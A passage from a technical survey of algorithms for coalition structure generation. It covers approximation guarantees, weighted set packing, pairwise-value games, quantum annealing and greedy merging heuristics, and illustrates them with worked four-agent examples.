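The limit of 275 holds because every unexamined structure consists of two singletons and a pair. The singletons are worth at most 140 together, and the pair is worth at most 135, the highest total of any division into two pairs. With the prices, β equals the true ratio, so it is the tightest guarantee possible for an answer worth 145.

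IP, the branch-and-bound solver that computes limits for each size pattern, shows a similar improvement on larger problems. In tests by Rahwan and colleagues, the best structure it had after reading the values was usually guaranteed to be worth at least 40% of the optimum. The general bound after searching the same structures is 2/n, which is 10% for 20 agents and 8% for 25. With 25 agents and the hardest value distribution they tried, IP found a solution worth 90% of the optimum in about a tenth of the time it needed for the optimal one.

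But limits based on the values can be worse than the general bound. In the earlier example where only {1}, {1,2}, {1,2,3} and so on have any value, the optimum is 1. With 20 agents, IP's highest remaining limit after reading the values is 19, so β = 19, while the general bound gives β = 10. Both are valid, so a solver can report the lower one. This takes almost no extra computation, since IP already examines the structures the general bound requires while it reads the values.

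Neither kind of bound measures how good the solution found actually is. Measuring that requires knowing the optimum, so researchers can do it only on problems that an exact solver can finish or that were built to have a known answer. Larson and Sandholm (2000) compared the average results of the Sandholm order, pure merging and pure splitting under four ways of choosing the coalition values. Each method did best in some setting, even pure merging, which gives no guarantee until it has examined every structure. The Sandholm order was the most consistent and always came close to the best.

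### Stopping dynamic programming early

For the searches above, the general bound after about 2^n steps weakens as the number of agents grows. *Approximate Coalition Structure Generation* (Service and Adams, 2010) gave the first algorithm that guarantees a fixed share of the optimum, one eighth, in O(2^n) time. The best previous guarantee in that time was 2/n of the optimum. For 30 agents, the new algorithm raises the guaranteed share from 6.7% to 12.5%, and the difference widens with more agents.

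Rahwan and colleagues describe another method by Service and Adams that lets the user choose β. It uses the usual dynamic programming table f, which the algorithm fills in only for groups of at most n/r agents, and a second table that gives the value of the most valuable coalition inside each group. The algorithm builds the second table by comparing each group's own value with the entries for the subgroups that leave out one agent, which takes about n·2^(n−1) comparisons.

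For every group C of at most n/r agents, the algorithm then adds the value of the best division of C to the value of the best single coalition outside C. It returns the combination with the highest total, and any leftover agents can form a coalition of their own. The result is within a factor of β = r of the optimum.

To see why, divide the coalitions of an optimal structure into r parts whose values are as equal as possible. Let P be the most valuable part, which is worth at least 1/r of the optimum, and let K be any coalition in it. Every other part must be worth at least as much as P without K, because otherwise moving K to that part would make the values more equal. So K together with any other part is worth at least as much as P, which is at least 1/r of the optimum.

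At least one of the r parts has at most n/r of the n agents. If that part is not P, the algorithm considers its agents as C. Their best division is worth at least as much as the part, and K lies outside C, so the sum is at least 1/r of the optimum. If that part is P, the best division of its agents is already worth that much.

In the four-agent example with r = 2, the algorithm computes f only for single agents and pairs. For C = {1,2}, the best division is worth 70, and the most valuable coalition outside C is {3,4}, worth 80. The sum is 150, and the algorithm returns the optimal structure {1}, {2}, {3,4}. But the method guarantees only β = 2, so from the guarantee alone, the optimum could be as high as 300.

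Ignoring constant factors, Rahwan and colleagues give running times of √n·2.83^n for β = 2, √n·2.38^n for β = 3 and √n·2.09^n for β = 4. For β ≥ 5, building the table of most valuable coalitions takes most of the time, so the running time stays at n·2^n.

These formulas are a poor guide to the actual saving, because the constants matter. Counting the steps for 30 agents gives a clearer picture. With 2^(s−1) candidates for each group of s agents, the work for groups of up to 15 agents is

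Σ (30 choose s) · 2^(s−1), for s from 1 to 15, ≈ 4.5 × 10^12.

The last column below assumes a billion steps per second and includes the 1.6 × 10^10 comparisons for the table of most valuable coalitions.

| Guarantee | Largest group in f | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (full dynamic programming) | 30 | 1.0 × 10^14 | 29 hours |
| β = 2 | 15 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 75 minutes |
| β = 3 | 10 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 36 seconds |
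| β = 4 | 7 | 1.5 × 10^8 | 16 seconds |

Accepting β = 2 reduces the time about 23-fold, but only about eightfold compared with ODP, which finds the optimum with a third of the splits. Moving from β = 2 to β = 3 saves far more, but β = 4 only halves the time again, because the table of most valuable coalitions then accounts for nearly all of the time.

A user can also stop the program at any point. For 30 agents, β falls to 4 when the program finishes the groups of 7 agents, to 3 when it finishes the groups of 10, and to 2 when it finishes the groups of 15. The remaining 96% of the work lowers β from 2 to 1.

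The method does not reduce memory use, because it still needs a value and a table entry for every coalition. At 40 agents, the work for β = 5 would take about six hours at a billion steps per second, but each table would need 8.8 terabytes. Service and Adams (2011), in *Randomized coalition structure generation*, report that randomization gives constant-factor guarantees in less time than all earlier approximation algorithms. However, a randomized algorithm still has to read the coalition values.

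### Getting within a few percent

A bound of 2 may be too loose to be useful. *Approximate Min-Sum Subset Convolution* gives two algorithms, introduced in the section on dynamic programming, that let the user set the permitted relative error ε as small as they like. One takes time proportional to 2^n · log M/ε, where M is the largest value, and the other takes time proportional to 2^(3n/2)/√ε.

These algorithms look for the split of each group with the lowest total value, but coalition structure generation needs the split with the highest. The paper extends the second algorithm to do this by subtracting every value from M and then minimizing. By itself, this step does not preserve relative accuracy. Suppose M = 1,000 and a group's best split has two parts worth 10 in total. After the subtraction, the total is 2,000 − 10 = 1,990. A 1% error then allows a difference of 19.9, more than the split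 was worth.

The error is small compared with M, but not necessarily compared with the group's own best value. That can be enough for the set of all agents, whose optimum is at least M if no values are negative. But the solver builds this optimum from smaller groups, and their errors add up.

The algorithm that depends on log M is easier to adapt from costs to values. It rounds costs up to multiples of a unit and repeats the calculation with units of different sizes. For values, it can round down instead. Rounding down never overstates a split's value, and with a unit suited to the value of the best split, it loses at most a fraction ε of that value. Every group therefore gets an answer within a fraction ε of its own optimum. Rounding all values to one common unit, as described earlier for inclusion–exclusion, gives a similar guarantee only for the set of all agents.

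One such calculation allows structures with two coalitions. Applying it to its own results allows four, then eight, so 30 agents need five rounds. The relative errors compound, so a total error of 1% requires an error of about 0.2% in each round. With values up to a million, log M is about 20, and the five rounds take roughly

5 × 20 × 500 × 2^30 ≈ 5 × 10^13

steps, even without the polynomial factors that the formula leaves out. ODP finds the exact optimum with 3.4 × 10^13 splits.

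The algorithm that does not depend on M does no better at this size. With ε = 1%, dividing by √ε makes it ten times slower, which more than cancels its sixfold advantage over 3^n for 30 agents. Both algorithms become faster relative to dynamic programming as the number of agents grows, but they also need a table of values for every group, which limits them to about as many agents as dynamic programming can handle.

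## When the values have known structure

When the structure of v is known, a solver can compute most of its 2^n − 1 values from a few, instead of having to read nearly all of them. For example, if a coalition's value is the sum of the weights between each pair of its members, 4,950 weights determine the values of all 1.3 × 10^30 coalitions that 100 agents can form.

The quality of the answer then depends on how accurate the assumed values are. Suppose they are all within δ of the true values, and a solver finds the best structure for them. At worst, the assumed values are too high by δ for each of the k coalitions in the solver's structure and too low by δ for each of the k* coalitions in the true optimum, so the solver loses at most (k + k*)·δ. If nobody knows δ, the adversary argument applies again and the loss has no limit.

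### A limit on coalition size

The simplest assumption is that no coalition has more than k agents. With k = 2, the problem becomes maximum-weight matching. Each agent is a point, and a line between two points has the pair's gain as its weight. The task is to choose the set of lines with the greatest total weight, where no two lines share an endpoint. Fast exact algorithms for this have existed for decades. In the four-agent example, the best choice is the single pair {3,4}, which gives the overall optimum of 150.

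With k = 3 the problem is NP-hard, although 100 agents have only 166,750 coalitions of up to three agents, and a laptop can store all their values. The difficulty comes entirely from conflicts between overlapping coalitions. *Breaking the √3 Barrier for Maximum Weighted 3-Set Packing* (Tong and Xu, 2026) cites a proof that even guaranteeing a value within a factor of 95/94 of the optimum, or about 99% of it, is NP-hard.

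Researchers study this problem as weighted set packing, in which each set has a value, called its weight. One application is kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors can swap donors in cycles of two or three patient–donor pairs. Each pair can take part in only one cycle.

The simplest method with a guarantee repeatedly takes the most valuable coalition still available. Each choice rules out at most k coalitions of the optimum, none more valuable than the one chosen, so the result is within a factor of k of the optimum. For k = 3, researchers reduced this factor to 2 in 2000, to 1.786 and then √3 (about 1.732) in 2023, and to 1.6908 in October 2026. A month later, *A (3/2+ε)-Approximation for Weighted 3-Set Packing* (Wang, Yu and Yu, 2026) reduced it to 3/2 + ε for any fixed ε > 0.

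Their algorithm improves a collection of sets by swapping a few sets in and removing those that overlap with them. In the first phase, it raises each set's weight to the power 12/7 and judges a swap by the sum of the results. This gives heavy sets extra influence and allows a stronger bound to be proved, but the algorithm sometimes rejects a swap that would increase the total weight. For example, it keeps one set of weight 16 over three sets of weight 6, although the three weigh 18 in total. In the second phase, it therefore looks for swaps of up to three sets that increase the actual weight.

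The running time is polynomial for each fixed ε but too long to be practical. To guarantee a factor of 2, the first phase has to consider swaps that bring in up to 15 sets at once, and 100 agents can form more than 10^60 collections of 15 disjoint trios. In practice, it makes more sense to use integer programming software. The program for 100 agents and coalitions of up to three has 166,750 variables, fewer than the program for 18 agents without a size limit.

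For larger size limits k, *Improved Approximation for Weighted k-Set Packing via a Simple Two-Phase Approach* (Taziki and Zenklusen, 2026) guarantees a factor of about 0.4226k plus a term that grows like log k. *Near Optimal Hardness of Approximating k-CSP* (2025) shows that for large enough k, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of k/(8 + ε) unless NP problems have fast randomized algorithms. Under that assumption, the best possible polynomial-time factor for large k lies between about k/8 and 0.42k.

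All these factors compare the result with the best structure within the size limit. This is the right comparison when the limit is a real restriction, as in kidney exchange or in freight partnerships that break down with more than three firms. But if the limit is there only to make the computation feasible, a larger coalition may be worth far more, and none of the guarantees account for that.

A similar restriction does have a known bound on how much value it can lose. Rahwan and colleagues describe a method that allows coalitions of any size but at most σ coalitions with two or more agents. If values are not negative, the best such structure is within a factor of ⌊n/2⌋/σ of the true optimum. This is because keeping the σ most valuable multi-agent coalitions of an optimal structure and splitting the others into singletons gives a structure the method allows. The optimal structure has at most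 ⌊n/2⌋ multi-agent coalitions, so the ones kept hold at least a share σ/⌊n/2⌋ of their total value.

The input can also be short because few coalitions are worth forming. If only a few hundred coalitions are worth more than the sum of their parts, a solver needs to consider only those. The general hardness results still apply, but Rahwan and colleagues report that integer programming software solved such problems with around 100 agents in a few milliseconds.

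### Interchangeable agents

Two agents have the same type if swapping one for the other never changes a coalition's value. A rescue operation may involve hundreds of people but only three types, namely firefighters, police officers and medics. The value of a team then depends only on how many of each type it has.

Aziz and de Keijzer (2011), in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, use this to solve the problem in polynomial time for any fixed number of types T. Describe a group by its counts (a₁, …, a_T), and let f(a₁, …, a_T) be the value of the best division of such a group. With f = 0 for the empty group,

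f(a₁, …, a_T) = max { v(b₁, …, b_T) + f(a₁ − b₁, …, a_T − b_T) },

where the maximum is over all non-empty coalitions that the group contains, so 0 ≤ b_i ≤ a_i for every type. This is dynamic programming on counts instead of sets. Each count takes at most n + 1 values, so the table has on the order of n^T entries. Filling in one entry means comparing at most about n^T coalitions, which gives n^(2T) steps in total.

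The exact number of steps is usually much lower than n^(2T). If there are n_i agents of type i, it is the product of (n_i + 1)(n_i + 2)/2 over all types. For 100 agents in five types of 20, this is 231^5, or about 6.6 × 10^11, while n^(2T) is 10^20. At a billion steps per second, the computation takes 11 minutes. If 96 of the agents share a type and the other four are all different, it takes fewer than 400,000 steps. Rahwan and colleagues report times of a few seconds for 100 agents and five types. If no two agents are alike, every factor is 3 and the total is 3^n, the same as for ordinary dynamic programming.

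The solver has to be given the types in advance, because finding them from the values can take exponentially many queries. Aziz and de Keijzer prove this with a game in which coalitions of more than half the agents are worth 1 and smaller ones are worth 0. Among the coalitions with exactly half the agents, one secret coalition is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The members of the secret coalition are one type and everyone else is the other, so a solver can identify the types only by finding that coalition. With 30 agents there are 155 million candidates, and the search takes about 78 million queries on average. The grand coalition is clearly optimal in this game, because it is worth 1 and no two coalitions worth 1 can form together. The proof therefore shows that discovering the types can be hard even when finding an optimal structure is easy.

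A solver can still find a good approximation when agents are only nearly alike. In the four-agent example, replacing agent 1 with agent 3 changes a coalition's value by at most 5. If a solver treats agents 1 and 3 as one type and uses agent 1's values for both, it reads 11 values instead of 15 and calculates a value of 150 for four structures. One of these is the true optimum, and the other three have a true value of 145.

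The problem can be hard even when v has a short description. In a weighted voting game, n agent weights and a quota determine every coalition's value, which is 1 if the coalition's total weight reaches the quota and 0 otherwise. If only a few different weights occur, the algorithm for types applies. With arbitrary weights, Aziz and de Keijzer show that guaranteeing any approximation factor below 2 is NP-hard. When the quota is half the total weight, the optimum is 2 if the agents can be divided into two groups of equal weight and 1 if they cannot. An algorithm with a factor below 2 would distinguish these cases and so solve the partition problem, which is NP-complete.

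A simple procedure achieves an approximation factor of exactly 2. It caps every weight at the quota, then adds agents to a coalition in any order, closing it and starting another whenever its weight reaches the quota. Each closed coalition weighs less than twice the quota, so the procedure loses at most about half of the possible winning coalitions.

### Skills

In a coalitional skill game, each agent has some skills and each task requires some. A coalition can perform a task if its members together have all the required skills, and its value depends on which tasks it can perform.

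If there are only a few skills, there are only a few types of agent, so the previous algorithm applies. With three skills, for example, there are at most eight types, one for each combination of skills. A second result, which Rahwan and colleagues describe in detail, allows any number of skills but requires few tasks and a small treewidth.

Treewidth measures how closely a network resembles a tree. To define it here, the agents are arranged in overlapping groups, called bags, which are joined in a tree. All the agents who share a skill must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags containing any given agent must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest bag, in the arrangement that makes the largest bag as small as possible. For a fixed number of tasks m and a fixed treewidth w, an algorithm finds the optimal coalition structure in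 time polynomial in the numbers of agents and skills, but exponential in m and w.

The algorithm first lists the possible combinations of tasks for the coalitions to perform. For each one, it checks whether some assignment of agents to coalitions supplies the skills those tasks require. It can check one bag at a time, ensuring only that any agent shared by neighbouring bags has the same assignment in both.

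Small treewidth is a restrictive condition because a bag has to hold everyone with a given skill. With w = 3, at most four agents can have the same skill. Each task can then be performed at most four times, so with three tasks, at most 12 coalitions matter. That leaves up to 50,388 combinations of tasks to check and up to 12^4 = 20,736 ways to assign the agents in a bag. The result is useful for organizations with many rare specialists, but not when half the agents share a skill.

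In this model, an extra member who brings no new skill never changes a coalition's value. The model therefore cannot represent the overhead of coordinating a larger team, which Guo and colleagues include in their values. A solver that relies on the model can add unneeded members to a team without lowering the team's modeled value.

### Pairwise values

In an induced subgraph game, each pair of agents i and j has a weight w_ij, and a coalition is worth the sum of the weights inside it:

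v(C) = Σ w_ij, for all pairs i, j in C.

A positive weight means two agents work well together, and a negative weight means they hinder each other. If no weight is negative, the grand coalition is optimal because it includes every pair's weight. If no weight is positive, putting each agent in its own coalition is optimal.

*Optimal Coalition Structures in Cooperative Graph Games* (Bachrach, Kohli and colleagues, 2011) uses a simple construction to show that the problem is NP-hard when there are both positive and negative weights. Suppose a manager gains 1 from working with each employee, pairs of employees who dislike each other have a large negative weight, and all other pairs have weight 0. The best structure puts the manager with the largest group of employees who all get along, and its value is the size of that group. Finding this group is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard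 even to approximate.

The manager's problem is just as hard to approximate. Bachrach and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a factor of n^(1/2−ε) unless P = NP, or n^(1−ε) unless NP problems have fast randomized algorithms. For 10,000 agents, n^(1/2) is 100, though these results describe how the factor must grow and do not settle any particular size. Bachrach and colleagues prove the same result when every weight is +1 or −1, so the hardness does not depend on extreme weights.

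These results may look surprising next to those for correlation clustering, a well-studied problem with the same optimal solutions. The task is to group items when some pairs are marked as similar and others as different. The score counts agreements, which are similar pairs placed together and different pairs placed apart. Putting all the items together satisfies every similar pair, and separating them all satisfies every different pair, so one of these two trivial solutions always achieves at least half of the best score.

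The two scores differ by a constant N, the total size of the negative weights. A structure worth V(CS) has V(CS) + N in weighted agreements, because each negative weight either lies inside a coalition and lowers V(CS) or lies between coalitions and counts as an agreement. Adding a constant does not change which structure is best, but it changes the ratios between scores. Suppose N = 100 and the best structure is worth 10, so it scores 110 as a clustering. The singletons are worth 0 as a coalition structure but score 100 as a clustering, which is 91% of the best score.

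Better guarantees are possible when many pairs of agents have zero weight. The table lists results that Bachrach and colleagues prove or collect. Here, agents are points, and a link joins every pair with a nonzero weight.

| Network of links | What a polynomial algorithm can achieve |
|---|---|
| Tree | The optimum |
| Treewidth below a fixed number | The optimum |
| At most Δ positive links per agent | Within a factor of Δ + 1 |
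| Planar (can be drawn without crossing links) | Within a factor of 18 |
| Any network | No factor of n^(1/2−ε), unless P = NP |

Removing all the negative links from a tree leaves groups connected only by positive links. No removed link can have both ends in the same group, because it would have formed a loop, and a tree has no loops. The groups therefore include every positive weight and no negative ones.

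Planar networks are a natural model for neighbouring countries or districts, but Voice, Polukarov and Jennings (2011) prove in *Graph Coalition Structure Generation* that the problem remains NP-complete for them. To get the factor of 18, Bachrach and colleagues divide the positive links into three forests and each forest into two sets of stars, where a star is one agent linked to several others. By the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to give linked agents different colours. The outer agents of a star then have at most three colours, and those of the same colour have no links with each other, so they can all join the centre without adding a negative weight. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 structures that together include every positive link. No structure can be worth more than the total positive weight, and the best of the 18 is worth at least 1/18 of it.

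### Upper limits from prices

A factor of 18 is too loose a bound to be very informative about a particular instance. The linear relaxation often gives a much tighter bound, but written out in full it has a variable for every coalition. Column generation avoids listing them all by starting with a few coalitions and adding others only when they could improve the relaxation's solution.

Solving the relaxation for a limited set of coalitions also produces a price for each agent. The solver then looks for the coalition whose value exceeds the total price of its members by the most. If this excess is positive, the solver adds the coalition and solves the relaxation again. Otherwise, the sum of all agents' prices is an upper limit on the value of every coalition structure, even though most coalitions were never added.

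In the four-agent example, the solver can start with the singletons, whose prices are their values, 30, 40, 25 and 45. The coalition {3,4} has the largest excess, since it is worth 80 and its price is 70. After the solver adds it, the relaxation is worth 150, and the prices of agents 3 and 4 must sum to 80 but can be split in several ways. If they are 25 and 55, {1,3} is worth 5 more than its price. If they are 35 and 45, {1,4} is worth 5 more than its price. Once the solver has added both pairs, the only possible prices are those from the full relaxation, 30, 40, 30 and 50. The solver can then prove the optimum with seven of the 15 coalitions in the program.

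The solver can also get an upper bound on the value of any structure if it stops early. At the initial prices, no coalition has an excess of more than 10, and the singletons have none. A structure of four agents contains at most two coalitions with two or more members, so it is worth at most 140 + 2 × 10 = 160.

This only works if the solver can find the best coalition at given prices without listing all of them, which depends on the structure of v. For pairwise values, the solver has to choose the coalition C that maximizes the sum of the weights inside C minus the prices of its members. This is a quadratic problem with one yes-or-no variable per agent. It is also NP-hard, but commercial software can often solve it for a few dozen agents. A heuristic can find coalitions to add, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so the last search has to be exact.

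*A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs* (Olariu, Frăsinaru and Policiuc, 2020) reports tests of the method on an ordinary PC, using random pairwise weights. The method handled up to 45 agents and always found structures within 1% of the upper limit. In one test with 40 agents, it found a structure worth 17.866, where the limit was 17.877. That test took 13 minutes and used 316 of about 1.1 trillion possible coalitions. Solving the relaxation for one instance with 45 agents took about an hour.

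Olariu and colleagues' solver is not quite exact, because it ended each search for new coalitions within a numerical tolerance and stopped branching after 40 subproblems. But the small gaps show that the relaxation gives almost the true optimum for these random weights, even though in theory no polynomial algorithm can offer a useful guarantee in the worst case.

### Replacing arbitrary values with pairwise ones

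Since pairwise values are so much easier to store and search, one can also use them as a substitute when the true values are not pairwise. Bistaffa, Chalkiadakis and Farinelli proposed this in *Efficient coalition structure generation via approximately equivalent induced subgraph games* (2022). Mohseni, Morstyn and colleagues (2024), in *A Competitive Showcase of Quantum versus Classical Algorithms in Energy Coalition Formation*, choose the weights by least squares, which minimizes

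Σ ( v(C) − Σ w_ij )²,

where the outer sum is over all coalitions and the inner sum is over the pairs in C.

The four-agent example shows how a pairwise fit can go wrong. A single agent has no pairs, so the weights have to be fitted to the coalitions' gains, which leaves the singletons exact. The pairs {1,2}, {1,4} and {2,4} have gains of −20, +5 and −15, which add up to −30, but {1,2,4} gains 5, so no set of pairwise weights can match all four gains. The least-squares weights, calculated here, give the following estimates for some of the coalitions.

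| Coalition | True gain | Pairwise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | −20 | −6.8 |
| {3,4} | +10 | +4.9 |
| {1,2,4} | +5 | −3.7 |
| {1,3,4} | 0 | +9.6 |

An exact solver for the pairwise game then returns the structure {2}, {1,3,4}, with an estimated value of 149.6. Its true value is 140, the same as leaving every agent alone. The error comes from replacing the original game with the pairwise one, so solving the pairwise game exactly does not remove it. A user who looks up the true values of the two coalitions will learn that this structure is worth 140, but not that another is worth 150.

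Least squares also keeps the average error small, while a solver searches for the coalitions with the highest estimates. These tend to be coalitions the fit has overestimated, like {1,3,4}.

Fitting the weights still requires reading every coalition's value, because the formula includes them all. For 45 agents, that means 35 trillion values. Fitting to a sample of coalitions saves queries, but the adversary argument then applies to every coalition outside the sample. Value models fitted by machine learning have the same problem.

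Mohseni and colleagues used it to divide prosumers, customers who both produce and consume electricity, into communities that share a meter. A community's value is the amount it saves the network operator. Since network costs depend on everyone's behaviour, they assumed that prosumers outside a community keep their individual meters. Even with this assumption, calculating each value requires solving a model of the power network. In comparisons with up to about 20 prosumers, the results were close to the true optimum. This is encouraging for these energy values, but it doesn't guarantee similar results for other applications or larger sizes.

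### Splitting with a quantum annealer

A quantum annealer is a machine that uses quantum effects to search for low values of a quadratic function of yes-or-no variables. It may not find the lowest. *GCS-Q* (Venkatesh, Macaluso and Klusch, 2022) uses one for pairwise games. The algorithm starts with the grand coalition and looks for the best way to split it in two, then does the same with each part until no split raises the total value.

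To write a split as a quadratic function, give each agent a variable x_i that is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The expression x_i + x_j − 2x_i·x_j is 1 if agents i and j are on different sides and 0 otherwise. A split loses the weights between the two sides, so the annealer has to minimize

Σ w_ij (x_i + x_j − 2x_i·x_j).

This needs only one variable per agent. The structure changes at most n − 1 times, since each split adds a coalition.

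The method is greedy, and it can fail even if every split is perfect. Nüßlein, Schuman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Less Greedy Quantum Coalition Structure Generation in Induced Subgraph Games*, point out that when three groups would be best, an early split may separate agents who belong together in the third. For instance, take four agents A, B, C and D with these weights:

| Pair | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
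|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −10 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 | +2 |

The optimum is {A}, {B}, {C,D}, worth 2. But the best first split is {A,C}, {B,D}, worth −2, since every other first split is worth −3 or less. The algorithm then splits both pairs and ends with four singletons, worth 0. It cannot reunite C and D, so no finite bound β holds for recursive splitting.

Venkatesh and colleagues report a running time that grows like n² and an expected worst-case quality of 93% of the optimum, but these figures come from different versions of the algorithm. The 93% is from a version that solved every split exactly on a classical computer, with up to 20 agents. The running time is from the annealer, whose results matched that version only up to 10 agents and then quickly became worse. That running time measures how long the annealer takes to return an answer, which may not be the best split.

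Mohseni and colleagues used a newer annealer and made a stronger claim. They reported that on larger problems the annealer's running time grew like √n, while that of three classical heuristics grew like n³, and that all four methods found structures of almost equal value. Some details of the comparison weaken this claim.

Mohseni and colleagues used random weights for the larger instances instead of energy problems, because solving the power network model would have taken too long. They drew the weights from a normal distribution like the one they had found for small energy problems, but ten times as wide, to see whether the performance depended on the distribution. For weights centred on zero, widening the distribution only multiplies every weight by ten, which leaves the ranking of the structures unchanged.

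The study measured quality by the average value per prosumer, because nobody had calculated the optimum for these instances. Solvers with equal averages could all be far from the optimum, particularly as the study used them inside the same recursive splitting scheme, where they can all make the same early mistake. Upper limits on the optimum would have shown how far off the results could be. Olariu and colleagues had already obtained such limits for up to 45 agents with the same kind of random weights, and these were within 1% of the values of the structures they found.

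The exact baselines were also slow. According to Nüßlein and colleagues, the exact solver for the pairwise problem was a general-purpose eigenvalue routine from a quantum computing library. Mohseni and colleagues describe it as impractical beyond 30 prosumers and report that IDP took several hours for 20. IDP took 3.7 seconds for 20 agents in the tests by Taguelmimt and colleagues, though the several hours may include more than the search.

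The measured √n growth can hold only over a limited range of sizes, because a program has to load every weight. Going from 100 to 400 agents doubles √n but raises the number of weights from 4,950 to 79,800. Within the measured range, the annealer kept up with classical heuristics, a better result than in many earlier tests of such machines on densely connected problems.

Nüßlein and colleagues later compared the results of several methods with the true optima on simulated energy networks of up to 28 agents. Splitting coalitions into up to four parts at a time, with classical software choosing each split, found the optimum in every instance. On the annealer, splitting into more than two parts made the results worse because it requires more variables and makes hardware errors more likely. The formulations that search for the whole structure in one run did not fit on the annealer beyond 12 agents.

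## Greedy rules and metaheuristics

When the values have no known structure and there are too many agents for an exact solver, a program can build one coalition structure by a simple rule, or start from an existing one and keep changing it. These methods read only a tiny share of the coalition values, so some of them can handle thousands of agents, but by themselves they don't guarantee the quality of the result. A greedy rule takes the option that looks best at each step and never reverses it. A metaheuristic is a general search scheme, such as simulated annealing or a genetic algorithm, adapted to the problem.

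### Five moves

Most of these methods search by making small changes to a structure. Rahwan and colleagues list five kinds of change. The table applies each to {3}, {1,2,4}, a structure worth 145 in the four-agent example.

| Move | Structures it leads to | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Split a coalition in two | {3}, {1}, {2,4}; {3}, {2}, {1,4}; {3}, {4}, {1,2} | 125, 145, 120 |
| Merge two coalitions | {1,2,3,4} | 140 |
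| Swap two agents from different coalitions | {1}, {2,3,4}; {2}, {1,3,4}; {4}, {1,2,3} | 145, 140, 135 |
| Move one agent to another coalition | {1,3}, {2,4}; {2,3}, {1,4}; {3,4}, {1,2}; {1,2,3,4} | 130, 135, 130, 140 |
| Isolate one agent | the same three as splitting | 125, 145, 120 |

None of these moves raises the value, so {3}, {1,2,4} is a local optimum. The moves reach 10 of the 14 other structures, but not the best one, {1}, {2}, {3,4}, which is worth 150. A search that starts from the grand coalition and repeatedly makes the best split can also get stuck at {3}, {1,2,4}, because its first step is a tie between that structure and {1}, {2,3,4}, both worth 145. It goes on to find the best structure if it picks {1}, {2,3,4}, but otherwise stops at 145.

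Each move changes at most two coalitions, so a program needs at most two new values to calculate the change in the total, however many agents there are. The number of possible moves varies much more. Thirty agents in ten groups of three have 750 neighbouring structures, but the grand coalition of 30 agents has 537 million possible splits. This is one reason greedy methods tend to merge coalitions rather than split them, since 30 singletons have only 435 possible mergers.

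Di Mauro, Basile and colleagues (2011), in *GRASP and path-relinking for Coalition Structure Generation*, cite a proof that at most n − 1 splits and mergers turn any structure of n agents into any other, including the optimum. Suppose one structure has a coalitions and another has b. Merging everything into one coalition and then splitting takes (a − 1) + (b − 1) moves, and splitting everything into single agents and then merging takes (n − a) + (n − b). The two routes add up to 2n − 2 moves, so the shorter one has at most n − 1. The same limit holds for moving one agent at a time, provided that an agent may also move to an empty coalition.

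With 30 agents, the optimum is therefore at most 29 moves from any starting point. But the search has no reliable way to tell which moves to make, because the value may fall along the way. From {3}, {1,2,4}, it can reach the optimum in two moves, by swapping agents 1 and 3 and then isolating agent 2. The swap doesn't raise the value, so a search that accepts only improvements never makes it.

### Taking the most valuable coalition first

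Shehory and Kraus proposed one of the first greedy methods for the problem in the 1990s. It ignores coalitions above a chosen size k and repeatedly picks the most valuable remaining coalition that doesn't overlap with those already picked, until every agent is in a coalition. The agents share the search by negotiating over who examines which coalitions. With 1,000 agents and k = 3, they have about 167 million coalitions to examine.

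The result depends heavily on k, even in the four-agent example:

| Size limit | Coalitions in the order chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | {1,2,3,4} | 140 |
| 3 | {1,2,4}, {3} | 145 |
| 2 | {3,4}, {1,2} | 130 |

The optimum has no coalition of more than two agents, so the limit of two agents per coalition does not exclude it. The loss comes from the second choice, where the greedy rule picks {1,2} because it is the most valuable coalition left, even though agents 1 and 2 are worth 50 together and 70 apart. Ranking by value favours large coalitions because they have more members. Ranking by the gain from joining avoids this. Here it picks {3,4}, finds no other coalition with a positive gain, and stops at a total value of 150.

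As the previous section explained, taking the most valuable coalition first gives a total within a factor of k of the best structure that respects the size limit. The much better ratio often associated with this kind of method, which grows only like log k, applies to set covering, which has a different objective. Each coalition has a cost, and the aim is to include every agent in at least one coalition at the lowest total cost. Repeatedly taking the coalition with the lowest cost per newly covered agent gives a total cost within a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of the minimum, or about 1.83 for k = 3.

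That factor applies when coalitions may overlap, and it bounds costs but not savings. Suppose the agents' separate plans cost 100 and the cheapest joint arrangement costs 60. A factor of 1.83 then permits a cost of about 110, which is worse than not cooperating.

A greedy rule can also serve as the first step of an exact solver. Ghazanfar and Prugel-Bennett, in *Novel Heuristics for Coalition Structure Generation in Multi-agent Systems* (2010), added one to IP, the branch-and-bound solver that searches one size pattern at a time. For a given pattern, the rule picks the most valuable available coalition of any size in the pattern, removes its members from the pool of agents and its size from the pattern, and repeats. Under NDCS, the value distribution that is hardest for IP, this gave structures worth over 80% of the optimum for 8 to 15 agents and over 75% for 16 to 22, in less than 0.4 seconds.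 IP can then go on to prove the optimum, and a better starting value lets it discard more branches. However, the rule needs the full table of coalition values, so it doesn't let IP handle more agents.

### Merging the best pair

*C-Link* (Farinelli and Bicego, 2013) does not need the full table. It adapts hierarchical clustering, a standard way to group data by repeatedly joining the two closest clusters. C-Link starts with every agent alone. At each step, it computes how much merging each pair of coalitions would raise their total value, then makes the best merger. It stops when no merger raises the total. With n agents, there are at most n − 1 mergers and at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare at each step, so the algorithm takes O(n³) steps.

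In the four-agent example, merging agents 3 and 4 gives the largest gain, 10, so C-Link merges them and reaches a total of 150. Every possible next merger would lower the total, by 20 for {1,2}, 10 for {1,3,4} and 5 for {2,3,4}, so C-Link stops with the optimal structure.

Suppose three agents are worth 1 each alone, any pair is worth 1.5 in total, and all three together are worth 100. Merging two singletons lowers the total from 3 to 2.5, so C-Link stops at once and returns 3, while the optimum is 100. C-Link never evaluates the grand coalition, so it would still return 3 if that coalition were worth a million. Its loss is therefore unbounded when coalition values are arbitrary.

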